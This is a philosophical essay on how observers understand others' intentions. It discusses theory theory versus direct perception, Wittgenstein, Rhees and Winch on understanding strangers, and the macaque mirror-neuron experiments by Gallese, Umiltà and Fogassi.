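Lavelle (2012), in *Theory-Theory and the Direct Perception of Mental States*, separates two claims in Gallagher's work. The weak claim is that the onlooker sees what her friend wants without consciously inferring it. The strong claim is that her brain makes no inference either, and so uses nothing like a theory.

Lavelle thinks the weak claim is compatible with theory theory, because theory theorists said that the brain needs a theory to produce the experience, not that people consciously apply one to the movements they see. She compares mental states to shingles. Bob sees red spots on his arm where his doctor immediately sees shingles, and the doctor can do this only because she has learned a theory about viruses. Some theory theorists have said that mental states are unobservable, but Lavelle thinks they did not need to. She admits that mental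 states may turn out to be more like neutrinos than shingles, since physicists detect neutrinos through the radiation they cause but, on many accounts, do not observe them.

A defender of direct perception may think this agreement is reached too easily. Krueger argues that experience is relevant to theories of the brain because how people experience one another determines what those theories have to explain. That seems true, but it doesn't show that theory theorists' explanation of that experience is wrong.

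The real conflict is over the strong claim, which Lavelle considers untenable. Her main argument comes from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who in 1981 criticised the psychologist James Gibson for a similar view about perception in general. They argued that the eye detects properties of light, and that different arrangements of objects can produce the same light, so the brain has to infer what is there by combining the light with other information. Lavelle adds that the problem arises twice with other people, because even once Bob's movement is clear, he might be picking up a cup to drink from it, to throw it at someone or to tidy it away.

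Gallagher and others replied that mirror neurons supply the missing information without any inference. Lavelle doubts they could do so alone. She imagines a visitor from a society where people throw the first cup of tea over their shoulder. If his mirror neurons respond to Bob's grasp as they do to his own, they will prepare him for the wrong action. The correct response depends on knowing the local customs, and this knowledge has to enter the process either inside the mirror system or outside it.

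Defenders can also reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument applies to cups and bottles as much as to people. If seeing a bottle involves unconscious inference, seeing the friend's intention may involve it too and still be just as direct. I think this is the best reply available, and many who say we "just see" what others are doing may want nothing more. But it gives up the strong claim, and it doesn't address the problem that Bob might be doing any of several things with the cup.

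### The same reach for a different reason

Suppose the friend is getting the beer for his sister and doesn't want one himself. The onlooker can't have seen that he wanted a beer, because he didn't, even if her experience was exactly what it would have been if he had wanted one. She did see him take a beer out of the refrigerator. To know then whom it was for, she would have to have heard his sister ask for it, or to know that he doesn't drink. Otherwise she has to wait until he hands it over.

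A defender can reply that this was an illusion, and that she can still see his desire in other cases. The existence of wax apples does not show that nobody ever sees a real one. If we apply Dretske's condition for seeing that someone is angry, described in the opening section, the onlooker can see that the friend wants a drink if he would not be reaching for the bottle unless he wanted one. This may be true when he is at home with one guest who never drinks beer, and false when he is hosting a party. If so, she might see that he wants a drink in the first case but not in the second, even though she could not tell the two experiences apart.

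Suppose that he is hiding the bottle from his father, who is about to arrive. She may see him glance at the door and push the bottle behind a bag of flour, but without knowing about the father, she could easily think that he was making room on the shelf. Meyer and Baggs are more optimistic about concealed aims, and cite a 2010 study by Morris and Lewis on footballers who pretend that an opponent has fouled them. People who watched videos of players falling mostly agreed about which falls were genuine, and were mostly right. Clues included the timing of the fall, rolls that the tackle could not have caused, and players clutching their faces after being struck on the chest. Meyer and Baggs infer that the players could not help giving information about their deceit. But a fake fall differs mechanically from a real one, because nobody has knocked the player over, whereas someone can push a bottle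 to the back of a shelf in just the same way to hide it or to make room.

Finally, suppose that the bottle is clear and unlabelled, and contains gin, which the friend has mistaken for water. An onlooker who knows it is gin may think she sees that he wants gin. Another, who also mistakes it for water, will think, correctly, that he wants water. To understand him, the better-informed onlooker has to know what he believes is in the bottle. She might work this out if she sees him fill a large tumbler, and it will be obvious when he takes a mouthful and stares at the glass. Before then, both onlookers can see that he means to drink from the bottle, but neither can see from the way he reaches for it that he has made a mistake.

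### Gibson's proposal

Meyer and Baggs think that defenders of direct perception have spent more effort attacking theory theory than saying what observers perceive. They propose to build on the work of Gibson, who held that the light reaching an animal already has a structure, produced by the surfaces around it and by its own and other things' movements. He called this structure information. He thought an animal perceives by learning to tell one structure from another, without needing to add a mental model or an inference. In 1951 he asked how we perceive that one person is being kind to another, and complained that psychologists had almost completely failed to look for what people pick out in such situations.

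This directly challenges Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise that light leaves open what is there. Animals move about and watch things change, and a changing pattern of light can rule out possibilities that the light at a single instant may leave open. Meyer and Baggs borrow an example from Brett Fajen, in which a cyclist approaches a junction as a vehicle crosses in front of her. As she rides forward, the scene appears to stream outwards from the point she is heading for. The vehicle covers part of this flow, but she can see from its own movement within the flow that she will pass safely behind it. The example shows how she could avoid a collision without inferring anything, but not how she could tell where the driver means to go.

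In the refrigerator case, the proposal works best when the friend's purpose shows in what he does over the next minute. If we watch to the end, fetching a beer for someone else is a different event from drinking it oneself. The reach itself may also vary slightly with what he means to do next, and experimenters have tried to measure this. But if the onlooker knows whom the beer is for because she heard his sister ask for it, a Gibsonian has to treat the request as part of the pattern she perceives. She heard it before he stood up, so she must have retained it, and a theory theorist will ask how that differs from having a belief and using it. The request also does not guarantee the purpose, since he could ignore his sister and drink the beer himself.

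The gin example is harder still. The friend may reach for the bottle exactly as he would if he knew what was in it, and then nothing in the light distinguishes the two cases. A Gibsonian could say that the information arrives later, when the friend tastes the drink. That is a reasonable account of the mistake, but it means that the onlooker could not perceive his intention while he was reaching, when she was supposed to be seeing it directly.

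Meyer and Baggs recommend that when researchers have not found the perceptual basis for some social property, they should assume they have not looked hard enough. This rule helps keep a research programme going, but it would also protect a false theory. Meyer and Baggs admit that researchers have yet to identify the variables they need, and that the approach depends on whether such variables exist and whether social animals use them.

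If they do exist, an observer might not need to resemble the person she is watching. Jacob also doubted this. Zahavi (2011), in *Empathy and Direct Social Perception*, reports Jacob's objection that the direct-perception account may require some similarity between the two people. In a 2005 passage that Lavelle quotes, Gallagher himself wrote that other people's intentions are "mirrored in our own capabilities for action", which suggests that he thought the observer's own abilities mattered. Meyer and Baggs, however, describe a 2015 study by Müller and colleagues in which dogs learned to distinguish pictures of happy and angry human faces at better than chance. The dogs could tell these expressions apart without being able to make them. It is less clear that they recognised anyone as happy or angry, since they only had to respond differently to two kinds of picture.

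## How a stranger understands people in an unknown country

The woman at the station and the guest in the kitchen grew up with ticket machines and refrigerators. In §206 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagined an explorer without this advantage, who arrives in an unknown country whose language is completely strange to him. Wittgenstein asked in what circumstances the explorer would say that the people there gave orders, understood them, obeyed them or rebelled against them. He answered that we interpret an unknown language by reference to "the common behaviour of mankind".

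This sounds like a plain statement that understanding requires shared reactions, but Rush Rhees and Peter Winch, philosophers who became Wittgenstein's literary executors, gave reasons to doubt that shared reactions come first and then make understanding possible. On the plain reading, the explorer hears a woman call out, sees a boy put down his bucket and run to her, and takes it that she has given an order, because people at home behave in much the same way.

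### Whose common behaviour

Even the wording of §206 is disputed. Eike von Savigny takes the German phrase to mean behaviour that members of the foreign community share with one another. If he is right, the explorer has to find regularities in what these people do, but need not act similarly himself. Hertzberg (2007), in *Very General Facts of Nature*, finds this reading strained, though he admits that it would fit better with §207. There Wittgenstein imagines people who seem to speak an articulate language, but whose sounds have no regular connection with their actions, and he concludes that we would not call it a language. This suggests that regularity is the test for whether people have a language. Hertzberg replies that we cannot say what counts as regular until we know which of these people's activities to compare, and that we learn this only as the people begin to make sense to us.

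If the boy with the bucket comes every time the woman makes a certain sound, she may be ordering him to come, inviting him to eat or warning him about a dog. The explorer learns more when the boy stays where he is. If she then shouts louder, and he looks at the ground and drags his feet, he begins to look as though he is disobeying her. An observer of von Savigny's kind could also record the dragging feet and learn that they usually follow shouting. It is much harder to see how the observer could get the idea that the boy was rebelling without already knowing about rebellion from somewhere else.

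The explorer can understand people without sharing all their reactions. In §185 Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to add two, but who continues from 1000 with 1004 and 1008 and thinks he is doing the same as before. Wittgenstein compares him to a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. In a village of such people, if the explorer pointed at a tree, everyone would look past his shoulder. But suppose he then sees a man turn the heel of his hand towards an axe, and the man's son fetch it. The explorer can work out the difference and turn his own hand round when he points. The gesture may never come naturally to him, but he knows what the man wants.

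The explorer manages this because so much else is familiar. The man wants something fetched, is satisfied when his son brings the axe, and would be annoyed if he brought a spade. If all of this had been different too, the explorer would have had no reason to think that the man was pointing at anything. So he doesn't need to share any particular reaction with the man, but he probably needs to share some.

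Wittgenstein also remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. This can hardly mean that we never know what a lion is trying to do, though people often quote it as if the minds of lions were closed to us. Anyone who can see that a cat is after a bird can see that a lion is after a zebra. The difficulty is in understanding what the lion says. Hertzberg raises a similar problem about another of Wittgenstein's examples, in which cattle stand on their heads, laugh and speak comprehensible words. He asks whether the cow would be parroting the words or responding in ways that made sense from a cow's point of view, and whether it would sound anguished, bantering or blasé.

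A lion that said "I'm going to the river" would raise the same questions. If it then stayed where it was, and otherwise lived as lions do, we would not know how to ask whether it had changed its mind or lied. If it apologised for the delay and set off, we would begin to understand its words, but its life would also have become less like a lion's. The remark therefore supports a claim about understanding speech, but gives much less support to the claim that we cannot tell what a creature wants unless we share its reactions.

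### Tending a wound and following a string

The primitive reaction mentioned in the opening section, tending someone who is hurt, comes from §540 of *Zettel*, a collection of Wittgenstein's remarks. He says there that people react this way to another person's pain as well as their own. In §541 he asks what "primitive" means here, and answers that such behaviour is presumably pre-linguistic and that a language-game (a use of words together with the activities it belongs to) is based on it. He also calls the behaviour "the prototype of a mode of thought and not the result of thought". In the next remark he says it would put the cart before the horse to claim that we tend someone because we believe, by analogy with our own case, that he is in pain. This directly challenges Mill, for whom the belief would have to come first.

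Wittgenstein discussed similar reactions in notes from 1937, later published as "Cause and Effect". Bertrand Russell had suggested that our understanding of causes must rest on an ability to see something like causal connections. According to Hertzberg, Wittgenstein was looking for what might be valuable in this suggestion. When something hits an object, we look from the object to what hit it. If a string moves, we may follow it to see who is pulling the other end, and when we find him we don't experiment to establish that his pulling moved it.

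Wittgenstein accepted that such reactions can be wrong, but he thought people can doubt and test whether one thing caused another only once they already treat things as causes. This reverses the empiricist picture, in which we first collect observations and then get the idea of a cause by noticing a pattern. It also suggests how the explorer might recognise a simple intention. If he sees a villager follow a twitching string into the bushes, he knows the villager is looking for whatever is moving it, and it would be odd to say he needed a theory about villagers to know this.

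Norman Malcolm gave great weight to these remarks in a 1982 essay on the relation of language to instinctive behaviour. He read Wittgenstein as saying that language grows out of what people do without learning or reflection, and he had good grounds for this. In "Cause and Effect" Wittgenstein wrote that the origin of a language-game is a reaction, and that more complicated forms can grow only from this. In §545 of *Zettel* he said that being sure someone is in pain, and doubting it, are both instinctive kinds of behaviour towards other people, and that our language extends this behaviour.

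Moyal-Sharrock, for example, defends a view of this sort in *Coming to Language*. She argues that language can arise only from reactions people share, not from a personal tic. In her account, a baby first cries from hunger, without any purpose, then learns to use gestures to get food, and eventually asks for it. She recognises that drill is not enough, because the child must also learn from others that there is a right way to use a word. But she thinks that the first human language, which nobody could have taught, evolved from shared natural reactions.

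If this is true, the local language, however strange, grew from behaviour the explorer also knows, so he might hope to trace it back to that behaviour.

### Why Rhees objected to foundations

Rhees criticised Malcolm's essay in a letter, published posthumously as *Language as Emerging from Instinctive Behaviour* (Rhees, 1997). He thought it dangerous to regard instinctive reactions as the foundations of language. In his view, the reactions Wittgenstein had in mind are primitive in relation to primitive means of communication, and the people who have them already speak. He thought we should emphasise how people take up such reactions in their ways of thinking and living, which we cannot reduce to instinct.

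People in two villages might both flinch when an old man stumbles, but in one village they rush to help him up, while in the other they turn away at once to avoid shaming him. An explorer who relied on the flinch alone would know that people in both villages had noticed the stumble, but he could easily think those in the second were callous. To understand what they mean by turning away, he has to know what part dignity, age and help play in their lives.

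Wittgenstein writes in §541 that the behaviour is presumably pre-linguistic, which counts against Rhees on one point. Knott (1998), in *Before language and after*, offers a solution. He agrees with those who place primitive reactions within language-games and not at their origin. But he thinks that some of our concepts include the idea that the language in which we use them supplements natural behaviour. For example, we could not explain what it is to say "that hurts" without mentioning that people also cry out. A philosopher can therefore discuss what people do before they speak without guessing at how language began.

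Hertzberg has a different complaint about Malcolm, that he writes as if a person's reaction to a cause could by itself give him an understanding of causality. Someone who takes a pebble out of his shoe has not asked anyone about a cause or pointed one out. The example lacks another person. Wittgenstein's story of the child who learns words in place of crying doesn't have this gap, because the cry is already expressive and adults respond to it. On the view Hertzberg takes from Winch and Knott, crying anticipates only the verbal expression of pain, and having the concept of pain involves more than that.

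Intentions fit Malcolm's model even less well because, as the discussion of Wittgenstein's cat showed, there is no natural cry that expresses an intention and that words could replace. Hertzberg observes that a child learning to express her intentions has to understand what it means to follow through on them. He adds that two people's agreement in how they use the word "intention" may show in the steps one of them takes after hearing what the other intends.

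"Shared reactions" could therefore mean reactions that fit together, even if they differ. If a villager tells the explorer that he intends to burn the grass on his field tomorrow, the explorer shows that he has understood by moving his tent. The villager, who has no tent to move, goes to look for dry wood. They react to the same intention in different ways, but they understand each other because their reactions fit together.

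Rhees had a more general reason for distrusting foundations. He denied that a common life is what makes people able to converse. Cockburn, in *Rush Rhees*, explains that people's common life is not independent of their ability to converse, so it cannot be what makes conversation possible. To describe how a woman uses the word "pain", for example, we have to mention that she answers "Can we move him now?" by saying that he is still in dreadful pain, that she tells others when someone next door needs help, and that she argues about whose foot hurts more. These are already exchanges with other people, so we cannot imagine each person using the word on her own and then finding, because the uses happen to match, that they can all talk to one another.

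Cockburn thinks that Wittgenstein himself struggled with this point. In *Zettel* he considers the statement that our concept of colour could not exist if people did not generally agree about the colours of things, then corrects "could not" to "would not". The original wording makes agreement sound like an external support for the concept, whereas in the corrected version agreement is part of what it is to have the concept.

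An obvious objection is that an explorer who studied the language before he left home can talk to the villagers because he knew their language before he met any of them. Cockburn accepts that this makes some sense. Rhees's claim is more plausible as an account of what it is to share a language than of how a given person comes to share it. Read this way, the claim allows psychologists to discover that some reaction in infancy helps children learn to speak, but it rules out treating that discovery as an explanation of what it is to understand someone.

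Cockburn also gives an example of a similar difficulty in familiar surroundings. Two people talk easily about their friend John, who is in pain, but one of them hardly attends to a tramp's pain and would think it ridiculous to miss a dinner appointment to help him. Cockburn declines to say whether the two mean something different by "pain". He does think that their contact in the conversation about John is compromised to some degree, because it would break down if they began talking about the tramp. Even people who have lived in the same street all their lives may share less than they suppose, and may not find out until a remark reveals the difference.

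### The man who poisons a chicken

Winch's best-known example came from the Azande, an African people who consulted oracles and believed in witchcraft. In one procedure, a man gives poison to a chicken, asks the poison a question, and takes his answer from whether the chicken lives or dies. An explorer watching this can see that the man is feeding the chicken something and cares what happens to it. The explorer could make all the same movements himself. But he might well conclude that the man was testing a new batch of poison or killing the chicken for food.

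In "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), Winch argued that a better-informed observer can still go wrong by treating the oracle as failed science. Hertzberg, in *Peter Winch*, emphasises that Winch did not consider the Azande poor reasoners, and did not need to deny that many of their ideas were false. They may judge as astutely as anyone, but within a different framework. Winch recommended comparing their practices with our ceremonies and rituals rather than our experiments. If he is right, an observer who corrects the man's chemistry has misunderstood both what the man is trying to do and what mistake he is making.

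In *The Idea of a Weltanschauung and Its Relation to Philosophy*, Hertzberg says critics misunderstood Winch when they took him to mean that the observer must accept whatever the participants say about themselves. His modern example is a researcher who wants to measure racism and asks people, "Are you a racist?" A white supremacist may say no because he thinks his opinions are simply rational, while someone appalled by racial inequality may confess to a residual tendency. The researcher has to understand both people before she can use their answers. The explorer may likewise reject the Zande man's account of what he is doing, but on Winch's view must then show that it conflicts with other things the man says and does.

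Towards the end of the essay, Winch suggested that the very idea of human life involves certain "limiting notions", and he named birth, death and sexual relations. The institutions built around these notions vary enormously, but the notions are central to every known society, so they can help us see the point of an unfamiliar practice. If the man with the chicken is asking whether his daughter will survive her fever, the explorer can grasp why the answer matters so much, because he too could lose a child. He can understand this although he has no inclination to poison chickens and may find the procedure repellent.

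Some readers thought Winch was setting limits in advance on what a society could be like, which would have been strange in an essay about how much societies differ. Hertzberg offers two milder interpretations. Winch may have observed that every known human group has these concerns, so it is not surprising that people usually reach some understanding across cultures. Or he may have been asking whether we could relate to a society without them as a human society at all. On either interpretation, these concerns help us see why people do things, but we can't predict from them what people will do.

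### An attitude towards a soul

The explorer also meets his first villager with an attitude towards him as a person, which doesn't depend on first forming the opinion that he is one. Wittgenstein said that his attitude towards a friend was an attitude towards a soul, and added, "I am not of the opinion that he has a soul." He rejected Mill's view that we must either believe other people to be alive or believe them to be automatons.

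Säätelä explains in *Human Beings and Automatons* that we may express an opinion merely in words, but an attitude shows in how we treat someone, and we would have to change as people to change it. Wittgenstein said that he might learn in a physiology class that human beings are automatons without changing his attitude towards anyone. When the explorer comes round a bend and meets a woman carrying water, he steps aside, keeps his hands where she can see them and tries a smile, without first concluding that she has a mind.

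This attitude is a reaction, but the two of them need not share it. She may, for example, take him for a ghost. The attitude makes him look for an intention in what she does, but he can still be completely wrong about what she intends.

Malcolm reported that Wittgenstein tried in his lectures to imagine people who lacked this attitude. They regard their slaves as automatons, although the slaves have human bodies and speak the same language as their masters. If an injured slave screams, the masters are no more horrified than if a ceiling had fallen on a printing press. Säätelä thinks the masters have enough information but lack the web of human relationships within which, according to Winch, such an attitude can show itself. Säätelä doubts that Wittgenstein seriously thought such a tribe possible, because the idea becomes unintelligible as we try to fill in the details.

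The masters, however, presumably need to know whether a slave who picks up a knife means to cut bread or to attack them. If they can tell, they are reliably identifying his goal while feeling nothing for him. If they also punish him for disobedience, they are treating him as someone who can refuse, and nobody treats a printing press that way. So the example doesn't show that attributing goals requires an attitude towards a soul, but it does suggest that people who give orders and respond to refusals will find it hard to avoid having one.

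Winch's later discussion of the Good Samaritan raises a similar question. A priest and a Levite pass a man whom robbers have left by the road, and the Samaritan stops to help. In Winch's view, the priest and the Levite would not have denied that a human being was in distress, but they never came to consider the man in that way. Hertzberg adds that they might even have ticked "agree completely" beside the principle that one should help people in distress. The Samaritan may have seen something different in the situation, as Winch held, but someone who walked past could still have known that the man was trying to attract his attention. Like Scheler's indifferent witness to the crying child, he could understand what the man wanted and do nothing.

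The reactions that help us understand others can also be unkind. In a 1987 paper, published in English as *Unity* (Winch, 2021), Winch replied to the objection that primitive reactions can just as well be immoral as moral. The objection was to the idea that such reactions are crucial in forming moral concepts, but it applies to the explorer too. If the explorer sees some youths following a lame boy and imitating his walk, he knows at once what they are doing, perhaps because he did the same thing at school. He may be ashamed of the memory, but it may still be what helps him understand them.

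### What remains of the claim about shared reactions

Hertzberg warns that it would be circular for the explorer to first find out how people react and then use their reactions to work out what they mean. He would already have to understand the language to know which reactions are relevant and in what way. For example, when the chicken dies, the man with the poison frowns. He may dislike the answer, regret the loss of a chicken or have the sun in his eyes. The explorer cannot tell which from the frown unless he already knows something about what the man is doing.

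This is a good objection to the simplest form of the checking claim, on which shared reactions settle whether an interpretation is correct, but it does not show that reactions are useless for checking. The explorer can guess that the man received bad news, notice that he then goes home and cancels a journey, and become more confident about both the frown and the procedure. Hertzberg himself says, in his essay on Winch, that our understanding of a person's engagement with a situation and our understanding of the situation each illuminate the other. The explorer's reasoning is somewhat circular, but this does no harm because he can revise either understanding. It would be a problem only if he insisted on completing his list of reactions before interpreting anything.

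Rhees's argument also counts against the causal claim when someone offers the claim as a philosophical explanation of understanding. But neither he nor Winch has shown that shared reactions do not help people understand one another, and we cannot predict from their arguments what experiments would find.

Their position is closest to the conceptual claim. Nobody could have the concept of an order or a promise without having dealt with people who gave orders and made promises. But people need not all do the same thing in these dealings. The woman commands and the boy obeys, and the explorer moves his tent because the villager is about to light a fire. Hertzberg also remarks that people's understanding of their own practices often shows most clearly when they correct one another or quarrel. An explorer who watched people only when they agreed would miss much of that understanding.

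Richter (2018), in *Winch on Understanding Other People*, shows that Winch's claim was limited. Winch held that understanding people is importantly connected with being practically in tune with them, and with wisdom, but is not the same as either. This seems right. A visitor may pick up the local manners quickly and fit in well with very little idea why anyone does anything, or he may get on badly with his hosts because he understands them so well.

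Winch and Rhees do not specify how much responsiveness is enough for understanding. We can clearly come to understand the man who looks from fingertip to wrist, but perhaps not the talking lion. It would be hard to draw a line between these cases in advance, and Hertzberg thinks that where we draw it will partly express our own relation to the people in question.

### Knowing the language and still not understanding

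In August 1949 Wittgenstein wrote to the economist Piero Sraffa that the older he got, the more he realised how terribly difficult it was for people to understand each other. He thought we were misled by how much they all looked alike. If some people looked like elephants and others like cats or fish, he wrote, nobody would expect them to understand each other. In the *Investigations*, just before the remark about the lion, he makes the similar point that we can enter a country with entirely strange traditions, master its language and still be unable to find our feet with the people.

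Sandis (2015), in *If Some People Looked Like Elephants and Others Like Cats*, compares this pessimism with the optimism of Wittgenstein's public writings, where he often treats doubts about other minds as confused. Sandis argues that the two are compatible. Wittgenstein tried to destroy metaphysical barriers, such as the idea that other minds are hidden in principle, but the barriers he struggled with were psychological. His public remarks are chiefly about knowledge, and his private ones about understanding individuals rather than whole communities. For Sandis, to understand a language is to understand a form of life, but to understand a person is "to understand a whole life".

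That would be too much to ask of someone who only wants to know what another person is doing. The woman behind the ticket buyer knew nothing about his life but was right about the ticket. Wittgenstein's letter is still a problem, though, for the view that shared reactions are enough. The people he found hard to understand had bodies like his, flinched and wept as he did, and often spoke his language. If he was right that people's similar appearance misleads us, the explorer may be more likely to misunderstand people in a country like his own than in one where everything is strange.

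Clot-Goudard (2024) would say that a stranger of this kind lacks a skill. In *Understanding Others, Conceptual Know-How and Social World*, he argues that we identify an action by exercising conceptual skills, which we acquire by taking part in the shared practices of a social world. He rejects the widespread idea that understanding others consists in attributing mental states to them, which makes gaining access to their minds seem like the main problem. He thinks that looking at how people acquire these skills also helps explain misunderstanding. For example, a traveller might rely on the skills he learned at home, see a man hand over six cows and lead a goat away, and conclude that goats are expensive there, when the two families are actually arranging a marriage.

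This seriously challenges the hope that the explorer can always fall back on natural reactions. Shared reactions such as flinching and weeping would not have told him about the marriage. *Wittgenstein and Tomasello on understanding intentions* goes further and argues, against the psychologist Michael Tomasello, that understanding intentions results from social agreement in practice, not from processes in individual minds, and that children do not develop it in their first year.

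This is hard to accept as a claim about every intention. The cat has never taken part in a practice with us, yet we can see what it is trying to get. Clot-Goudard's account fits the cat more easily, since an observer may have acquired her concepts among other people and then apply them to a creature that shares none of their customs. How much the observer and the observed must have in common seems to depend on the intention. The explorer will know at once why a villager jumps back from a snake. But if the same man walks round his hut three times before going in, the explorer may have to live there for months before learning why, and even then may need to be told.

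## What a monkey's mirror neurons register when it watches a hand

Gallagher and some simulation theorists both rely on mirror neurons to explain how an observer understands an action. The evidence began with recordings from macaque monkeys, which researchers at the University of Parma first published in 1992. The recordings show in some detail what makes particular cells fire, but it is less clear whether they show that the monkey understands what it sees.

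### Recording one cell at a time

The first recordings came from area F5, a region towards the front of the macaque's brain that helps control the hand and mouth. Its cells fire when the monkey grasps, holds or tears something. *Understanding motor events* (di Pellegrino et al., 1992) reported that many of them also fire when the monkey watches an experimenter do something similar, such as pick up food from a table.

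Four years later, Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) published a fuller study, *Action recognition in the premotor cortex*. They inserted fine tungsten electrodes into F5 in two monkeys and isolated the impulses of single cells. Each monkey had to pick up raisins, pieces of apple and solid objects of various sizes, using different grips. The monkey then watched an experimenter grasp food, put it down, hand it to a colleague, wave or make threatening gestures. The researchers recorded these actions and the cell's activity on the same videotape so that they could match them.

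Gallese and colleagues recorded from 532 cells and found 92 that fired both when the monkey acted and when it watched, which they called mirror neurons. The monkey had to see a hand or mouth acting on an object for these cells to respond. They did not respond to a raisin on its own, a face, a waving hand, or a grasp mimed without an object, and they responded weakly or not at all when the experimenter used pliers. More than half responded to only one kind of observed action, most often grasping.

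A monkey normally sees its own hand when it grasps something, so a purely visual cell might have fired both when the monkey grasped and when it watched. Gallese and colleagues therefore tested 14 of the cells while the monkey grasped in the dark, and all of them still fired. They also checked whether the monkey was making small movements as it watched. Its hand and mouth muscles showed no activity, and none of 49 cells in the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly, responded to the sight of the action.

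The match between what the monkey did and what it saw was often loose. In 29 of the 92 cells it was strict, down to how the action was carried out. One such cell fired when the monkey dug food out of a hole with its index finger and when the experimenter did the same, but not when the monkey picked up food between finger and thumb. Another 56 cells were "broadly congruent", and most of these fired when the monkey performed one kind of act but when it saw any of two or more kinds. Three of the 56 fired when the monkey grasped with its hand and when it saw the experimenter grasp with either his hand or his mouth. The remaining seven cells had no clear match.

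### A grasp that ends behind a screen

People can usually tell that someone reaching behind a cereal box is getting something from the back of the shelf. In *I Know What You Are Doing*, Umiltà, Kohler and colleagues (2001) asked whether mirror neurons would respond to an action when the monkey couldn't see its end. An experimenter stood behind a metal frame about two metres from the monkey and reached for an object. In some trials the monkey saw the whole grasp. In others an opaque screen covered half the frame, so the hand disappeared before it touched the object, although the monkey knew the object was there.

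Umiltà and colleagues tested 37 mirror neurons from F5 in these conditions, and 19 of them responded to the hidden grasp. Seven fired as strongly as when the whole action was visible, and nine fired less strongly. The other three fired more strongly when the grasp was behind the screen or gave a mixed result. Across all 37, activity was higher after the hand had vanished than while it was approaching, so it is unlikely that the cells were just responding to the visible start of the reach.

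The most important comparison was with a mimed grasp behind the screen. The monkey saw a hand make the same movement and disappear at the same place, but it knew there was nothing to grasp, and the neurons did not respond. Umiltà and colleagues recorded the path of the experimenter's hand and found no systematic difference that could have revealed whether an object was there. They also ruled out that the firing merely reflected memory of the object, because it followed the timing of the action and did not begin when the object appeared.

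The experimenters concluded that a monkey's motor system can represent an act that the monkey cannot fully see, and that this supports the view that mirror neurons underlie the recognition of actions. The monkey's prior knowledge that there was an object behind the screen did affect how its cells responded to a movement. But the experiment does not show whether the cells helped the monkey to recognise the grasp or fired because other parts of its brain had already identified it.

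### The same grasp, to eat or to put away

Action identification is telling that a hand is grasping a raisin, while intention identification would be telling why, for example that the person means to eat it. Fogassi and colleagues (2005), in *Parietal Lobe*, claimed that some mirror neurons make intention identification possible. These neurons were in the inferior parietal lobule, which lies behind F5 and connects directly to it.

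The researchers first recorded cells while the monkeys themselves acted. In one condition a monkey grasped a piece of food and ate it, and in another it grasped an object and placed it in a container for a reward. Of 165 cells that were active during grasping, about two-thirds fired more during one kind of grasp than the other, before the eating or placing had begun. The difference persisted in the cells they tested with identical pieces of food in both conditions.

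The two grasping movements differed slightly. The monkey's wrist reached a peak speed of 68.4 centimetres per second when the monkey was going to eat and 62.8 when it was going to place the object. Fogassi and colleagues therefore moved the container close to the monkey's mouth, which raised the speed for placing to 74.8. If the cells that fired more for eating had been responding only to the faster reach, they should now have fired more for placing. All 14 that the researchers tested still fired more for eating.

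They then had an experimenter perform the two actions while the monkey watched. Of 41 mirror neurons, about three-quarters responded differently to his grasp depending on whether he was going to eat what he took or place it. Most of these fired more for eating. The researchers could compare preferences during watching and acting in 19 cells, and 16 of them had the same preference in both. Fogassi and colleagues inferred that the cells allow the observer "to understand the agent’s intentions".

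They explained the result by supposing that the cells form chains. To eat a raisin smoothly, a monkey has to prepare to bring it to its mouth while still closing its fingers, so it would help to have some grasping cells in an eating chain and others in a placing chain. If the sight of someone's grasp activates a cell in the eating chain, the monkey is already set to expect the next step.

*Mirror, Mirror in the Brain, What's the Monkey Stand to Gain?* (Allen, 2010) cites the result as evidence about F5, but Fogassi and colleagues had no such data for F5 and argued only that it probably worked the same way. Bonini and colleagues later addressed the question directly in *Ventral premotor and inferior parietal cortices make distinct contribution to action organization* (2010).

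"Intention" is also too strong a word for the difference between the two groups of cells. A cell that responds more strongly to grasping to place is sensitive to what the experimenter will do next. He might be placing the object in the container to tidy up, to save it for later or because the experiment requires it, and the design doesn't distinguish these reasons. In Anscombe's terms, the cells may register one step further along the series of things the man is doing, but there are usually more steps after that.

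### From a seen movement to an intention

The discoverers of mirror neurons soon proposed, in *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (1996), that the neurons' activity represents the observed action and is the basis for understanding it. Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues later developed this into the direct-matching hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, when a monkey sees a hand close on a raisin, the cells it would use to grasp a raisin itself become active. Because the monkey knows what its own grasping achieves, it understands that the experimenter is getting hold of the raisin.

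On this hypothesis, the visual analysis of the hand has no meaning for the monkey until the sight of the hand is matched in the monkey's motor system. The hypothesis allows that other processes may sometimes help, but it treats the motor match as primary.

Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman connected the recordings with simulation theory in a 1998 paper. They suggested that mirror neurons might let an animal detect some of other animals' mental states, and that this might be part of, or a precursor to, a more general ability to read minds. In the simplest version, the monkey's motor system reproduces the experimenter's movement and works back to the goal the movement would serve if the monkey made it. The monkey then attributes that goal to the experimenter.

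A simulation can also start from a guess. Suppose the monkey guesses that the experimenter wants the raisin. It feeds this goal into its own motor system without acting on it, and the system produces the movement the monkey would make to get a raisin. If this matches what the experimenter is doing, the monkey attributes the goal to him; if not, it tries another guess. This version explains how a simulation could test an interpretation, but not where the first guess comes from. It also has trouble explaining why the cells did not respond to the mimed grasp. If they were silent because the monkey had no goal to try out, then the monkey had already recognised, without their help, that the movement was not an attempt to get anything.

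### One movement and two intentions

In 2005 Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod objected that the same movement can serve many different intentions. Suppose a keeper picks up a grape between her finger and thumb, on Monday to eat it and on Tuesday to drop it into a bucket for another monkey. If she reaches at the same speed and with the same grip on both days, a monkey that reproduces her movement in its own motor system will reproduce the same movement both times. It then has no reason to infer from the movement that she will eat the grape on Monday but drop it into the bucket on Tuesday.

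Direct matching does better with the keeper's immediate aim. On both days that aim is to get hold of the grape, which is also the result of the monkey's own grasping. The objection therefore doesn't refute direct matching as an account of action identification, but it shows that matching the movement alone cannot be enough to identify the further intention. The guest who watched her friend take out a beer for his sister had the same difficulty identifying his further intention.

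Csibra, in *Action mirroring and action understanding*, treats the problem as one of probability and sets it out with Bayes's rule:

p(goal | action) = p(action | goal) × p(goal) / p(action)

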